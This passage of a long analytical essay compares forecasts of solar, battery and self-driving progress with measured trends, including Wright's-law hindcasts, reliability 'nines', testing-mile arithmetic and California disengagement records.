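In their summary, Dardour and colleagues attribute this to more expensive borrowing, mostly in China, but their data suggest that lower output mattered at least as much. New solar farms in 2025 produced 16.5% of what they would produce in constant full sun, down from 17.4% the year before. Each panel therefore produced about 5% less electricity, which cancels nearly all of a 6% saving on construction. Sites and weather vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to how well factories make panels.

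Panels also make up a shrinking share of the cost of a solar farm. In the countries that Dardour and colleagues examined, panels and the inverters that convert their output for the grid account for 35% of the cost on average. The rest is mounting, wiring, grid connection, labour, permits and finance. Even if panels and inverters were free, a farm would still cost about two thirds as much. In Germany, the cost of building a solar farm rose 40% in 2025 while panel prices fell.

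Over a longer period, module prices and the cost of solar electricity have fallen together. Solar electricity cost $408 per megawatt-hour in 2010, and its cost has since fallen by about 14% a year. But a forecaster who used the module trend to predict the price of electricity in 2025 would have been wrong, for reasons that could not be found in module data.

### What the energy models projected

The trend forecast for solar was too pessimistic, but the models that informed climate policy were much more so. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with integrated assessment models. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and not one of the projections reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year.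 The differences add up quickly over a decade:

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Cost left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Average of the 2,905 projections | 77% |
| 6% | Above every projection | 54% |
| 10% | Farmer and Lafond's trend for modules | 35% |
| 15% | Actual fall for solar systems, 2010 to 2020 | 20% |

Modules and whole systems differ, so the third row is only a rough comparison. Still, a forecaster who extended the module trend would have come much closer than any of the nine teams. Way and colleagues also mention a 2010 forecast that used plain Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020. It was far more accurate than any projection at the time from these models or from the International Energy Agency.

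All 2,905 numbers were wrong in the same direction. The modellers might object that these were projections of what would happen under some assumed policy, not forecasts. That is a fair point about any single scenario, but it doesn't explain an error shared by all of them. The long-run projections of electricity costs that Way and colleagues plot were also too high, even though they come from the scenarios with the strongest climate policy and the fastest technical progress.

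Many of these models include Wright's law, but modellers add two restrictions that make solar look more expensive. A typical model calculates the cheapest way to supply the world's energy over many decades, treating future costs as known. With an unrestricted learning curve, the cheapest plan includes building huge amounts of solar early, because doing so makes solar cheap later. Modellers consider that physically or politically unrealistic, so they limit how fast solar can grow and set a floor below which its cost cannot fall. Actual costs have already fallen below several of these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such floors exist.

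The experts had the right law but overrode it with their own judgment about its limits. Like the nuclear forecasts, this is evidence that the kind of quantity being forecast does not fully explain how accurate a forecast is.

Not all expert judgment did this badly. Farmer and Lafond compared their forecast with two earlier surveys of solar experts. In one, individual experts gave much narrower ranges than the trend method did, which suggests they were too sure of themselves. In the other, from 2008, experts estimated the chance that panels would cost less than $0.30 per watt by 2030, and their answers were broadly similar to the trend method's estimate of about three in four. The price is already below that level. The trend models in the 2021 comparison of six energy technologies were also too pessimistic, but their errors were smaller than the experts', at least for technologies like these.

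The comparison also involves some hindsight. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies stays roughly constant, and that the energy models do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. A modeller in 2010 who assumed that every promising technology would get 10% cheaper a year would have been wrong about most of them, including carbon capture, whose cost has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. But solar prices had already been falling for more than 30 years by then, so there was good reason to treat solar differently.

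Forecasts again differ from the past trend. Dardour and colleagues project that the cost of building solar farms will fall by about 40% between 2025 and 2035, or 5% a year, after falling about 13% a year since 2010. They present this as indicative, not as a prediction. It could be right, because Wright's law also implies a slower decline when production grows more slowly, and PV Tech reports that module shipments did not grow between 2024 and 2025. But forecasters in 2010 also expected the decline to slow, and they were wrong.

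### The battery record

BloombergNEF, an energy research company, has surveyed the price of lithium-ion battery packs every year since 2010. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) gives a price of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour for 2010, in 2025 dollars. The price was $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), and it reached $108 in 2025. The price therefore fell 93% in 15 years, or about 16% a year.

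The decline in battery pack prices reversed in 2022, when raw materials became more expensive, and again in 2026. The latest survey, published on 1 December 2026, found an average price of $117 per kWh, 5% more than in 2025 after inflation, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

Trend methods would have forecast most of this record well. Way and colleagues used Wright's law to hindcast battery prices from regularly spaced starting dates, using actual later production, and most of the later prices fell inside the 95% forecast intervals. The hindcasts for electrolysers did worse because their record is short and volatile.

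For 2026, though, the analysts' forecast was closer than the trend. In December 2025 BloombergNEF forecast that the average pack would cost $105 the next year, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). That is about $108 in 2026 dollars, while extending the 16% trend from 2025 gives about $93. The actual price of $117 was 8% above the analysts' forecast and 25% above the trend. The analysts had information that a price series doesn't contain, such as which metals were getting more expensive. One forecast for one year doesn't overturn the general result, but it seems plausible that specialists forecast better than the trend over one year but not over ten.

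They also missed the main cause of the rise. Demand for batteries that store electricity for the grid grew faster than expected in China, and the supply of lithium iron phosphate cells, the cheapest common type, became tight. The average price of a pack for stationary storage fell 45% in 2025, to $70, then rose 23% in 2026, to $89. Manufacturing costs are unlikely to swing that much in two years, so market conditions probably caused most of the change. McKerracher doubts that shrinking profits explain the long decline, since margins dipped only slightly in the first half of 2025 while prices kept falling.

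Policy explains another part. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* that the survey price includes transport and tariffs. North American pack prices rose 16% in 2026, to $145, while European ones fell 4%, to $130. American tariffs and the cost of local factories drove the increase, and China also raised taxes on batteries. Forecasting what Americans pay for batteries therefore depends partly on forecasting trade policy, which experience curves don't predict.

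Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, told Kothari that such disruptions are typically not enough to change the path over five or ten years. On that view shocks fade, whereas in a random walk they are permanent. BloombergNEF expects the price to fall again in 2027, which would fit either view. A stronger test is whether it falls fast enough to return to its earlier trend line.

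The average price can also fall because buyers switch to a cheaper type of battery. In 2025 lithium iron phosphate packs cost $81 per kilowatt-hour, and packs with nickel manganese cobalt, another common chemistry, cost $128, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). When a carmaker switches from the second to the first, the average falls even if neither type has become cheaper. Buyers do save money this way, but once everyone has switched, switching can't lower the average any further.

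### The $100 battery pack

For years the car industry treated $100 per kilowatt-hour as the battery price at which electric cars would cost about the same as petrol cars. The date when batteries reach that price is a good test of whether dates are hard to forecast only because there is usually no trend to extend. Battery prices follow a well-measured trend, so if the lack of a trend is the only obstacle, this date should be easy to forecast.

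By the end of 2023, the average price of a battery pack had fallen from $1,474 to about $147 per kilowatt-hour in 13 years, or 16% a year, in 2025 dollars. Extending that trend gives $103 in 2025 and about $89 in 2026, so the price should have fallen below $100 in the 2026 survey. The forecast for 2025 was only 5% too low, but the 2026 price was $117, so it has still not fallen below $100.

In 2025 the average battery pack price was only 8% above the $100 threshold, and at the old rate of decline it would have reached $100 in about five months. A year later it was 17% above. The small error in the 2025 price forecast did not matter to a buyer, but it left the date of reaching $100 uncertain. If prices now fall 5% a year, the average pack will reach $100 around the end of 2029. If they go back to falling 16% a year, it will do so in 2027.

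It also depends on which packs count:

| Packs | 2025 price (2025 dollars) | 2026 price (2026 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| All packs, world | 108 | 117 |
| Electric cars, world | 99 | 104 |
| Lithium iron phosphate, world | 81 | 88 |
| Stationary storage, world | 70 | 89 |
| All packs, China | 84 | 88 |
| All packs, North America | 121 | 145 |

BloombergNEF counted 2025 as the second year, after 2024, in which packs for electric cars were below $100. Prices later went back above that level, partly because of inflation. The 2025 price of $99 becomes about $102 in the dollars of the 2026 survey, so the same batteries went from below $100 to above it although nobody paid more for them.

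A price target needs to specify which year's dollars it uses. A $100 target in 2013 dollars would be nearly $140 today, and the average pack has cost less than that since 2024. A target that isn't adjusted for inflation gets harder to reach every year. A 2013 prediction that packs would cost $100 by 2024 could therefore be right or wrong depending on which dollars the forecaster meant. The same kind of ambiguity made Mullins's flying-car forecasts hard to score.

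### When electric cars cost the same as petrol cars

Even a precise date for the $100 pack would not give the date when electric cars match petrol cars on price. According to McKerracher, they had done so for almost every type of car in China by the end of 2025, but not in Europe or North America, in large part because batteries cost more there.

At average pack prices, a 60 kilowatt-hour car battery cost about $2,200 more in North America than in China in 2025, and about $3,400 more in 2026. The technology is the same in both places, and the Chinese pack price hardly changed. American buyers moved further from parity mainly because of tariffs and local production costs.

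Parity also depends on the rest of the electric car, how large a battery buyers want, and the price of the competing petrol car, which can change too. A forecaster who got the global battery trend right would still have to guess all of these for each market. No single date could have been right for the whole world, since China reached parity while North America was still paying 44% more for its batteries.

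## What a reliability threshold demands

A battery pack that costs $108 per kilowatt-hour instead of the targeted $100 still works, though its buyer pays 8% more than planned. But a self-driving car that crashes ten times as often as a human driver is hardly a usable product unless someone sits behind the wheel to supervise it.

A reliability threshold is a maximum failure rate. To state one exactly, a forecaster has to define a failure, choose a unit of use to count failures against (miles, flight hours, requests), describe the conditions in which the system must work, and set the highest acceptable rate. An example is "no more than one death per 100 million miles, on any American road in any weather". Limiting it to dry motorways would make it much easier to meet. Nobody could score a forecast of when "cars that drive themselves safely" will arrive, because the phrase leaves these terms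 undefined.

Engineers usually state the success rate and count its nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its online services, a service with four nines can be down for about 53 minutes a year. Percentages make late progress look small, since going from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point but removes 99 of every 100 failures.

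Failures that occur at the same rate can also do very different amounts of harm. In Google's example of an app that stores contacts, users are mildly annoyed if profile pictures sometimes fail to load, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, the company may have to shut it down until engineers fix it. A system can therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of failure, and the threshold for the worst kind is usually the hardest to meet.

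### Average performance

Tests of AI systems mostly report an average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the average hides what a user most needs to know. Suppose two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, each succeed 80% of the time. The first always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance on every task. A user who knows which 80 tasks the first agent completes can rely on it for those tasks, but would need to check every result from the second.

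Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The steady agent scores 1 on every task and the erratic one 0.36. Other measures cover how well an agent copes with reworded instructions or broken tools, and whether its stated confidence predicts its success. They keep severe harm out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still get a good average. Across 15 models, two benchmarks and 24 months of releases, average accuracy rose much more than reliability did. Two benchmarks are not many, but the result suggests that a trend in average accuracy may be a poor guide to when a system will be dependable.

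### Tasks with many steps

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task fails nearly two times in three, and at 99.9% it fails about one time in ten. Each extra nine allows a task ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

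Real failures are often not independent. Nikhil Mungel, writing in VentureBeat, points out that the steps of an office workflow share logins and network connections, so one outage can stop all of them. For the same failure rate per step, shared failures can raise the share of tasks that succeed. If the only failures come from network outages that stop every step in 1% of tasks, then 1% of steps fail but 99% of 100-step tasks succeed. The formula, which assumes independent failures, gives 37%.

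Recovering from errors probably matters more. If a checker catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Engineers can get this improvement without making any step more accurate.

### The human driver

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, used this kind of arithmetic to explain why self-driving cars were taking so long. Americans have about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion, or 99.99999999% reliability. (Vance's figure has one nine too many.) Vance compares this with a text-generating system from the AI safety group Redwood Research, which had reached about 99.997%. Its failure rate was roughly 300,000 times the driver's, though its failures were not fatal.

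This is a rough estimate. The death rate comes from official statistics, but the 100 decisions per mile is a guess, and 10 or 1,000 would move the answer by a nine in either direction. The number of nines depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit of driving | Chance of a death | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, at 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion | 99.99999999% |
| One mile | 1 in 100 million | 99.999999% |
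| One 10-mile trip | 1 in 10 million | 99.99999% |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |

All four rows describe the same driver.

Readers who commented on *Humans are very reliable agents* raised a better objection, that people can correct most bad decisions with later ones, as when a driver drifts out of a lane and steers back. Some of the reliability also comes from the engineers who designed the roads and cars. A driverless car uses those same roads, so its software doesn't have to supply all ten nines itself, but it does have to avoid mistakes that neither a later decision nor a seat belt can make up for.

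Other commenters argued over whether the standard should be the average driver, drunk drivers included, or a sober and attentive one. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), put the American death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013 and noted that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If all of those deaths disappeared and the miles stayed the same, the rate would fall to about 0.64, which is a large change for public health but only about a quarter of a nine.

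### Failures too rare to count

Suppose a car's true failure rate is f per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − f)^n, which is very close to e^(−fn) when f is small. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below f needs enough failure-free miles that a car with a rate of exactly f would manage them only 5% of the time:

e^(−fn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/f ≈ 3/f

For the human death rate, this gives Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7/f, or 435 million miles.

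Showing that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed to show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance that the test would detect it:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
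| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles would include about 100 deaths, roughly the number needed to distinguish a rate of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from one of 1.09. Detecting an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles. A safer car is also harder to check, because it produces fewer failures to count. Costs do not become harder to measure as they fall, because a cheap solar panel has a price on its invoice just as an expensive one does.

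Testers can instead count crashes or injuries as a proxy for deaths. This works if driverless cars have the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers, which they may not. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so a low count of small failures can be a poor guide to the risk of large ones.

The formula also shows that a short demonstration proves little about reliability. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that an early Google car had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was very close. If that drive covered 20 miles, it ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one every seven miles. Human driving causes deaths at a rate about ten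 million times lower.

All of these figures assume that the car and the way people use it don't change during the test. Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list, and still thinks Kalra and Paddock are right about anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. A company that updates its software every month is, strictly speaking, testing a new car each time, and has to argue that miles driven with earlier versions are still valid evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulations, staged scenarios and pilot projects, and they expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

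### How much work a nine takes

Karpathy explains the long wait by saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved only the first nine. He thinks his team added two or three more in about five years at Tesla.

Taken literally, his claim describes a smooth curve. If each nine takes an amount of work w, then after total work E the failure rate is

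f = f₀·10^(−E/w)

where f₀ is the failure rate at the start. This is the general form of Moore's law, with work in place of years and failures in place of cost. A team that did the same amount of work every year would see its failure rate fall by the same percentage every year. Two nines in five years is a fall of 60% a year, and three nines is 75%, compared with about 10% a year for solar modules. Anyone with a good record of such a failure rate could extend it, estimate its volatility and run hindcasts, just as Farmer and Lafond did for costs. So reliability need not be unpredictable in principle.

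The cost of solar electricity has fallen about ninefold since 2010, nearly the tenfold improvement that one nine represents, and that was enough to transform the market. But a car that fails on one 10-mile trip in ten needs six more nines before it fails as rarely as human drivers kill someone, which would take 10 to 15 years at the Tesla pace. If "90%" refers to decisions instead of trips, the car needs nine more nines and 15 to 22 years. Karpathy does not say which he means. Both estimates are too long in one respect, since most failures don't kill anyone, but they show how much a date can depend on the unit.

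Others think each nine is harder than the last. Google warns that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before it. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The March of Nines*, calls the idea that every nine takes equal work "workplace folklore" and says some technologists estimate that each takes ten times more work. Eight nines take eight units of work if every nine takes the same amount, and about 11 million if each takes ten times as much as the one before.

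None of them offers measurements. Karpathy is speaking from memory, and Google's figure comes from running online services. Google gives no data and doesn't define the size of a step.

Even the pessimistic versions are smooth curves. If each nine takes ten times the work of the last, the failure rate is roughly inversely proportional to the total work, which is Wright's law with a learning rate of 50%. If each nine takes 100 times the work, the learning rate is 29%. Solar power has a learning rate of about 20%, so a tenfold cut in the cost of a panel takes about 1,300 times the cumulative production. By that measure, a nine is easier to get than a tenfold cut in the cost of solar panels, and self-driving is harder mainly because it needs so many nines.

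A failure rate is a sum over many causes, just as a cost is a sum over many parts. It should therefore fall smoothly while several causes matter about equally, but it will stall when one hard-to-fix cause produces most of the remaining failures. Kelly objects that "extrapolation doesn't work" for reliability, because reaching the next nine means doing something new, such as adding backups or reorganising the company. But solar manufacturers also had to keep finding new ways to cut costs, and their trend held.

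### Situations missing from the data

Engineers can fix a cause of failure more easily once they have seen it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the difficulty of self-driving to the combination of rare dangerous events and a huge variety of driving situations. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether a cyclist is ahead, combine into more than a million situations.

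A simple model shows why progress is slow when failures come from many rare situations. In the model, a car handles 10,000 kinds of situation fatally wrong, and each kind arises once per billion miles. Together they cause a fatal failure every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles meets about 100 of these situations, nearly all of different kinds. If the engineers fix every one perfectly, about 9,900 kinds remain and the failure rate falls by about 1%.

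In this model every nine takes the same number of miles, about 2.3 billion, which agrees with Karpathy. The result changes if some situations are much rarer than others. Suppose equal numbers of kinds of situation arise once per 10 million miles, once per 100 million, once per billion, and so on. The failure rate is then inversely proportional to the miles driven, and each nine takes ten times as many miles as the last. That seems closer to real roads, where new and rarer situations keep turning up.

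Both views could then be right about the same project. If each nine takes ten times as many miles as the last, but the fleet's total mileage also grows tenfold in the time it takes to gain one, the nines arrive at a steady pace. This is Sahal's argument about the two cost laws, with miles in place of production. This pattern may describe Tesla, whose sales grew quickly in Karpathy's years there. A forecaster who extends the steady pace is therefore assuming that the fleet will keep growing.

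In the model, a car can handle a situation only after it has met it. But people slow down when they see something they don't understand, and a car can do the same, or stop and ask a remote operator. This makes the car safer but less useful, because a car that stops too often blocks the road. Patel raised a stronger objection with Karpathy, arguing that newer AI models have a general understanding of the world, so nobody has to train them on every odd event. Karpathy was only partly persuaded and thought the models still had many gaps. If Patel is right, progress could be faster than any record of past failures suggests.

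### A standard that moves

Kalra and Paddock call the human benchmark a moving target. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got safer. It then rose to nearly 1.4 in 2021 before falling again. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, puts it at 1.19 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025 in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), and at 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The National Safety Council estimates 1.12 for the same half-year in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. The gap between the two counts is larger than the net change in the agency's rate between 2013 and 2025. To pass the test, a failure-free fleet would have to drive 267 million miles on the council's figure and 294 million on the agency's. A forecaster can ignore differences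 of this size, because even the fall since 1994 is only about a fifth of a nine.

The level of safety that the public and regulators demand could change far more. They might accept a car as safe as the average driver, or insist on one ten times safer, which requires an extra nine of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause a death about every 3.7 million hours. For driverless cars, the aviation figure would be about 270 times stricter than matching human drivers, which would require roughly two and a half more nines and add four to six years at the Tesla pace.

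The owner of an online service chooses its reliability threshold, so a forecaster can ask what it is. Google set a lower target for YouTube in 2006 than for its business products because adding features quickly mattered more at the time, and it weighs the price of each extra nine of availability against the revenue it would bring in. The threshold for driverless cars depends on regulators, insurers and the public, who can change their minds after a bad crash. Kalra and Paddock want regulators to plan for this by reviewing and revising the rules on a schedule as evidence comes in. Anyone forecasting a date for legal driverless cars therefore also has to forecast the rules.

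## Self-driving cars: the promised dates and the measured record

The modern race to build driverless cars began in 2004, when DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. The best of the 15 entries covered about 7 of the 142 miles. A Stanford team won the next year, and in 2007 the contest moved to a 60-mile urban course where the cars had to obey traffic laws. In 2009 Google hired members of the Stanford team for the project that became Waymo, now a sister company of Google. Rinehart (2024) tells this history as a long-time doubter in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*.

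Such quick progress made the rest of the job look small. The economist John Quiggin was one of many who expected driverless cars soon. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (John Q, 2021), he traced the mistake to the desert trials, which seemed to show that transport would now improve as fast as computing but had solved only the easiest part of the problem.

### The promises

Most of the famous predictions came from executives. Rinehart and Gizmodo collected many of them in a 2021 article on failed forecasts. The table lists the main ones from outside Tesla and shows which of the four events each one referred to: a working demonstration, performance reliable enough to use, legal permission or wide sale.

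| Said in | Who | Prediction | Due | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google co-founder | Ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Reliable use | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project | Urmson's 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | 2019 | Wide sale | Has not happened |
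| 2015 | Wang Jing, Baidu | Baidu will offer driverless cars to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Wide sale | Missed |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft's president | Most Lyft rides will be in fully autonomous cars "within five years" | 2021 | Wide sale | Lyft closed its project in 2021 |
| 2016 | Ford | Mass production of cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Wide sale | Ford stopped funding its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
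| 2017 | Honda | A car that drives itself in some conditions, with a driver ready to take over | 2020 | Wide sale | On the market in March 2021 |
| 2018 | General Motors | Mass production of cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2019 | Wide sale | GM gave up on robotaxis in 2024 |

Most of these predictions were about widespread sale, which comes last and depends on the other three events. Ford and GM also needed regulators to accept a car that a passenger could not steer. Honda promised only a car that still needed a driver, and delivered it about three months late.

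Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, made many predictions, which are in a separate table. He gave the 2015 prediction to *Fortune* magazine and the 2021 and 2022 predictions to Tesla's investors.

| Said in | Prediction | Due | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tesla will be making self-driving cars | 2016 | Wide sale | Missed |
| 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Reliable use | Missed |
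| 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Demonstration | Missed |
| 2019 | One million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Wide sale | About 1,300 in December 2026 |
| 2019 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, "probably two years from now" | 2021 | Wide sale | In service in two Texas cities in 2026 |
| 2020 | The basic functions for driving anywhere without a human will be complete | 2020 | Unclear | Missed |
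| 2021 | The car will drive more reliably than a human | 2021 | Reliable use | Tesla's first robotaxis, in June 2025, still had a monitor on board |
| 2022 | The car will be safer than a human driver | 2022 | Reliable use | As above |

In 2013 Musk predicted self-driving cars in three years, and by 2020 he was always predicting them by the end of the current year. A forecaster who had learned from the earlier misses would have moved the date further off. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car apparently driving itself, and according to Rinehart a former Tesla engineer later testified to having helped stage it.

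### Forecasters who came closer

Gizmodo also quotes a 2017 forecast from the consultancy McKinsey that has proved fairly accurate. McKinsey expected cars that could drive without a human in limited areas to appear within about five years, but thought validating them might take years because they would have to encounter so many uncommon situations. Waymo's public service began three years later, in one limited area.

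Brad Templeton, who advised Google's car project in its early years, came even closer with a much longer-range prediction. Asked at a 2013 event in London when robotaxis would arrive there, he answered 22 June 2026. The exact day was a joke, but he says it rested on serious estimates. According to *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), three companies were waiting for British regulators to let them start as the day approached, so the cars were about ready when he expected. This is only one successful prediction, however, and Templeton himself chose to write about it.

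The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the best-known sceptic. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every January for 32 years. Brooks (2020), the second of these reviews, found none that had been too pessimistic. Nearly all the predictions about cars give a year before which something will not happen:

| Brooks's prediction | Not before | What happened |
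|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Regular service in San Francisco from 2023 |
| Such services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo ran in at least 13 areas by November 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point, even in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo had opened to riders across San Francisco by 2024 |

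The 2032 prediction looks eight years too pessimistic, though Brooks might not count a service whose cars get remote help from humans. In 2020 he refused to count Waymo's early rides in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, partly because a remote safety driver watched every ride and the taxis stopped running when it rained. Waymo's staff still help its cars remotely, so under a strict reading the prediction has not been proved wrong.

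A "not before" date is also easy to get right, because it is wrong only if the event happens sooner. Someone who wrote "not before 2100" beside every item would have had a perfect score for decades. Brooks took a risk by choosing fairly near dates, but his score is not comparable with that of a forecaster who has to name the year.

### What California counted

Neither the executives nor their critics based their dates on a measured trend. One possible trend was in public records. Since 2014 California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements, the occasions on which a test driver takes over or the system hands back control because the technology has failed or safety requires it. The reports cover December to November, except the first, which covers 14 months. For Waymo (Google's project until late 2016) they show:

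| Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1,260,000 | 114 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 1,454,000 | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2,326,000 | 292 | 7,965 |

Waymo (2019) reported that its disengagement rate fell 50% in 2018. But progress was uneven, as the rate improved fourfold in 2016, barely improved in 2017, and got almost four times worse between 2020 and 2021.

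Part of this is chance, because with only 21 disengagements in 2020, luck could have produced anything from about 13 to 32. Where the cars were tested matters more. Waymo did much of its early testing on quiet suburban roads and then moved into San Francisco, where, according to The Frisc, the state cleared it in September 2021 to drive with nobody at the wheel. A car that has improved a lot can still have a worse disengagement rate after moving to harder streets.

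Companies also decide for themselves which takeovers to report. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the statistic messy because different teams report different things. In 2016 the parts maker Delphi reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or one every 18 miles, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*. Waymo's rate was almost 300 times better, and differences between the cars are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The measure also discourages caution, since a test driver who takes over early to be safe makes the company look bad.

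The record of Cruise, GM's self-driving company, shows that miles per disengagement is a poor measure of safety. The Robot Report noted that Cruise averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020 and more than 60,000 in the second half of that year. In 2023 California suspended Cruise's permit after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says that disengagement reports are not for comparing companies. Companies don't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which they need for a full commercial service, so a company's best-proven driving can drop out of the record once that service begins. Total test miles also fell from over 9 million to 4.5 million in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle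 Permit Holders* (2025), and were back above 9 million a year later. The department now proposes to replace disengagements with other counts, such as traffic violations, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

### Would extending the curve have helped?

Suppose a forecaster in early 2020 wanted to know when Waymo's cars would crash no more often than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles means one every 526,000 miles. If every disengagement would otherwise have been a crash, the cars needed to reach 526,000 miles per disengagement, and they were at 13,219. The time to get there is

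years = ln(526,000 / 13,219) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

From 2016 to 2019, miles per disengagement grew 37% a year, which gives a forecast of 11.7 years, or 2031. Including the 2015 report raises the growth rate to 81% a year and shortens the forecast to 6.2 years, or 2025.

But most disengagements would not have been crashes. Google ran simulations for its first report and estimated that 13 of the 341 would have ended with the car touching something, about 1 in 26. The threshold falls accordingly:

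| Share of disengagements that would have been crashes | Miles per disengagement needed | Date at 37% a year | Date at 81% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 526,000 | 2031 | 2025 |
| 1 in 10 | 53,000 | 2023 | 2021 |
| 1 in 26 | 20,000 | 2020 | 2020 |

By late 2023, according to a study that Rinehart quotes, Waymo's driverless cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers. So the lower two rows were about right and the top row was too late. But the forecaster had weak grounds for choosing among the rows, since the 1-in-26 figure came from one company's simulations of one year's driving and included contacts, such as touching a traffic cone, that are not reported crashes. Anyone who trusted the bottom row would then have looked wrong, because the cars passed 20,000 miles in 2020 but fell back below 8,000 the next year.

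Farmer and Lafond's formula also gives an estimate of the error. The four yearly changes from 2015 to 2019 have a volatility of 0.61, about four times that of solar modules. For a forecast six years ahead, the typical error is a factor of about ten, compared with 1.5 for solar, which has 33 yearly changes. Extending the trend of 81% growth a year to 2021, two years later, gave 43,000 miles per disengagement, more than five times the actual figure. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast was off by a factor of nearly four, but over twelve years.

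When Ford and Lyft made their promises in 2016, their executives could not have fitted a trend because the state had published only one year of data. By early 2017, a forecaster had two data points, with a fourfold improvement between them. Extending that trend gives 2019 even on the strictest threshold, the same year that GM later promised, so early extrapolation would have been as optimistic as the executives were.

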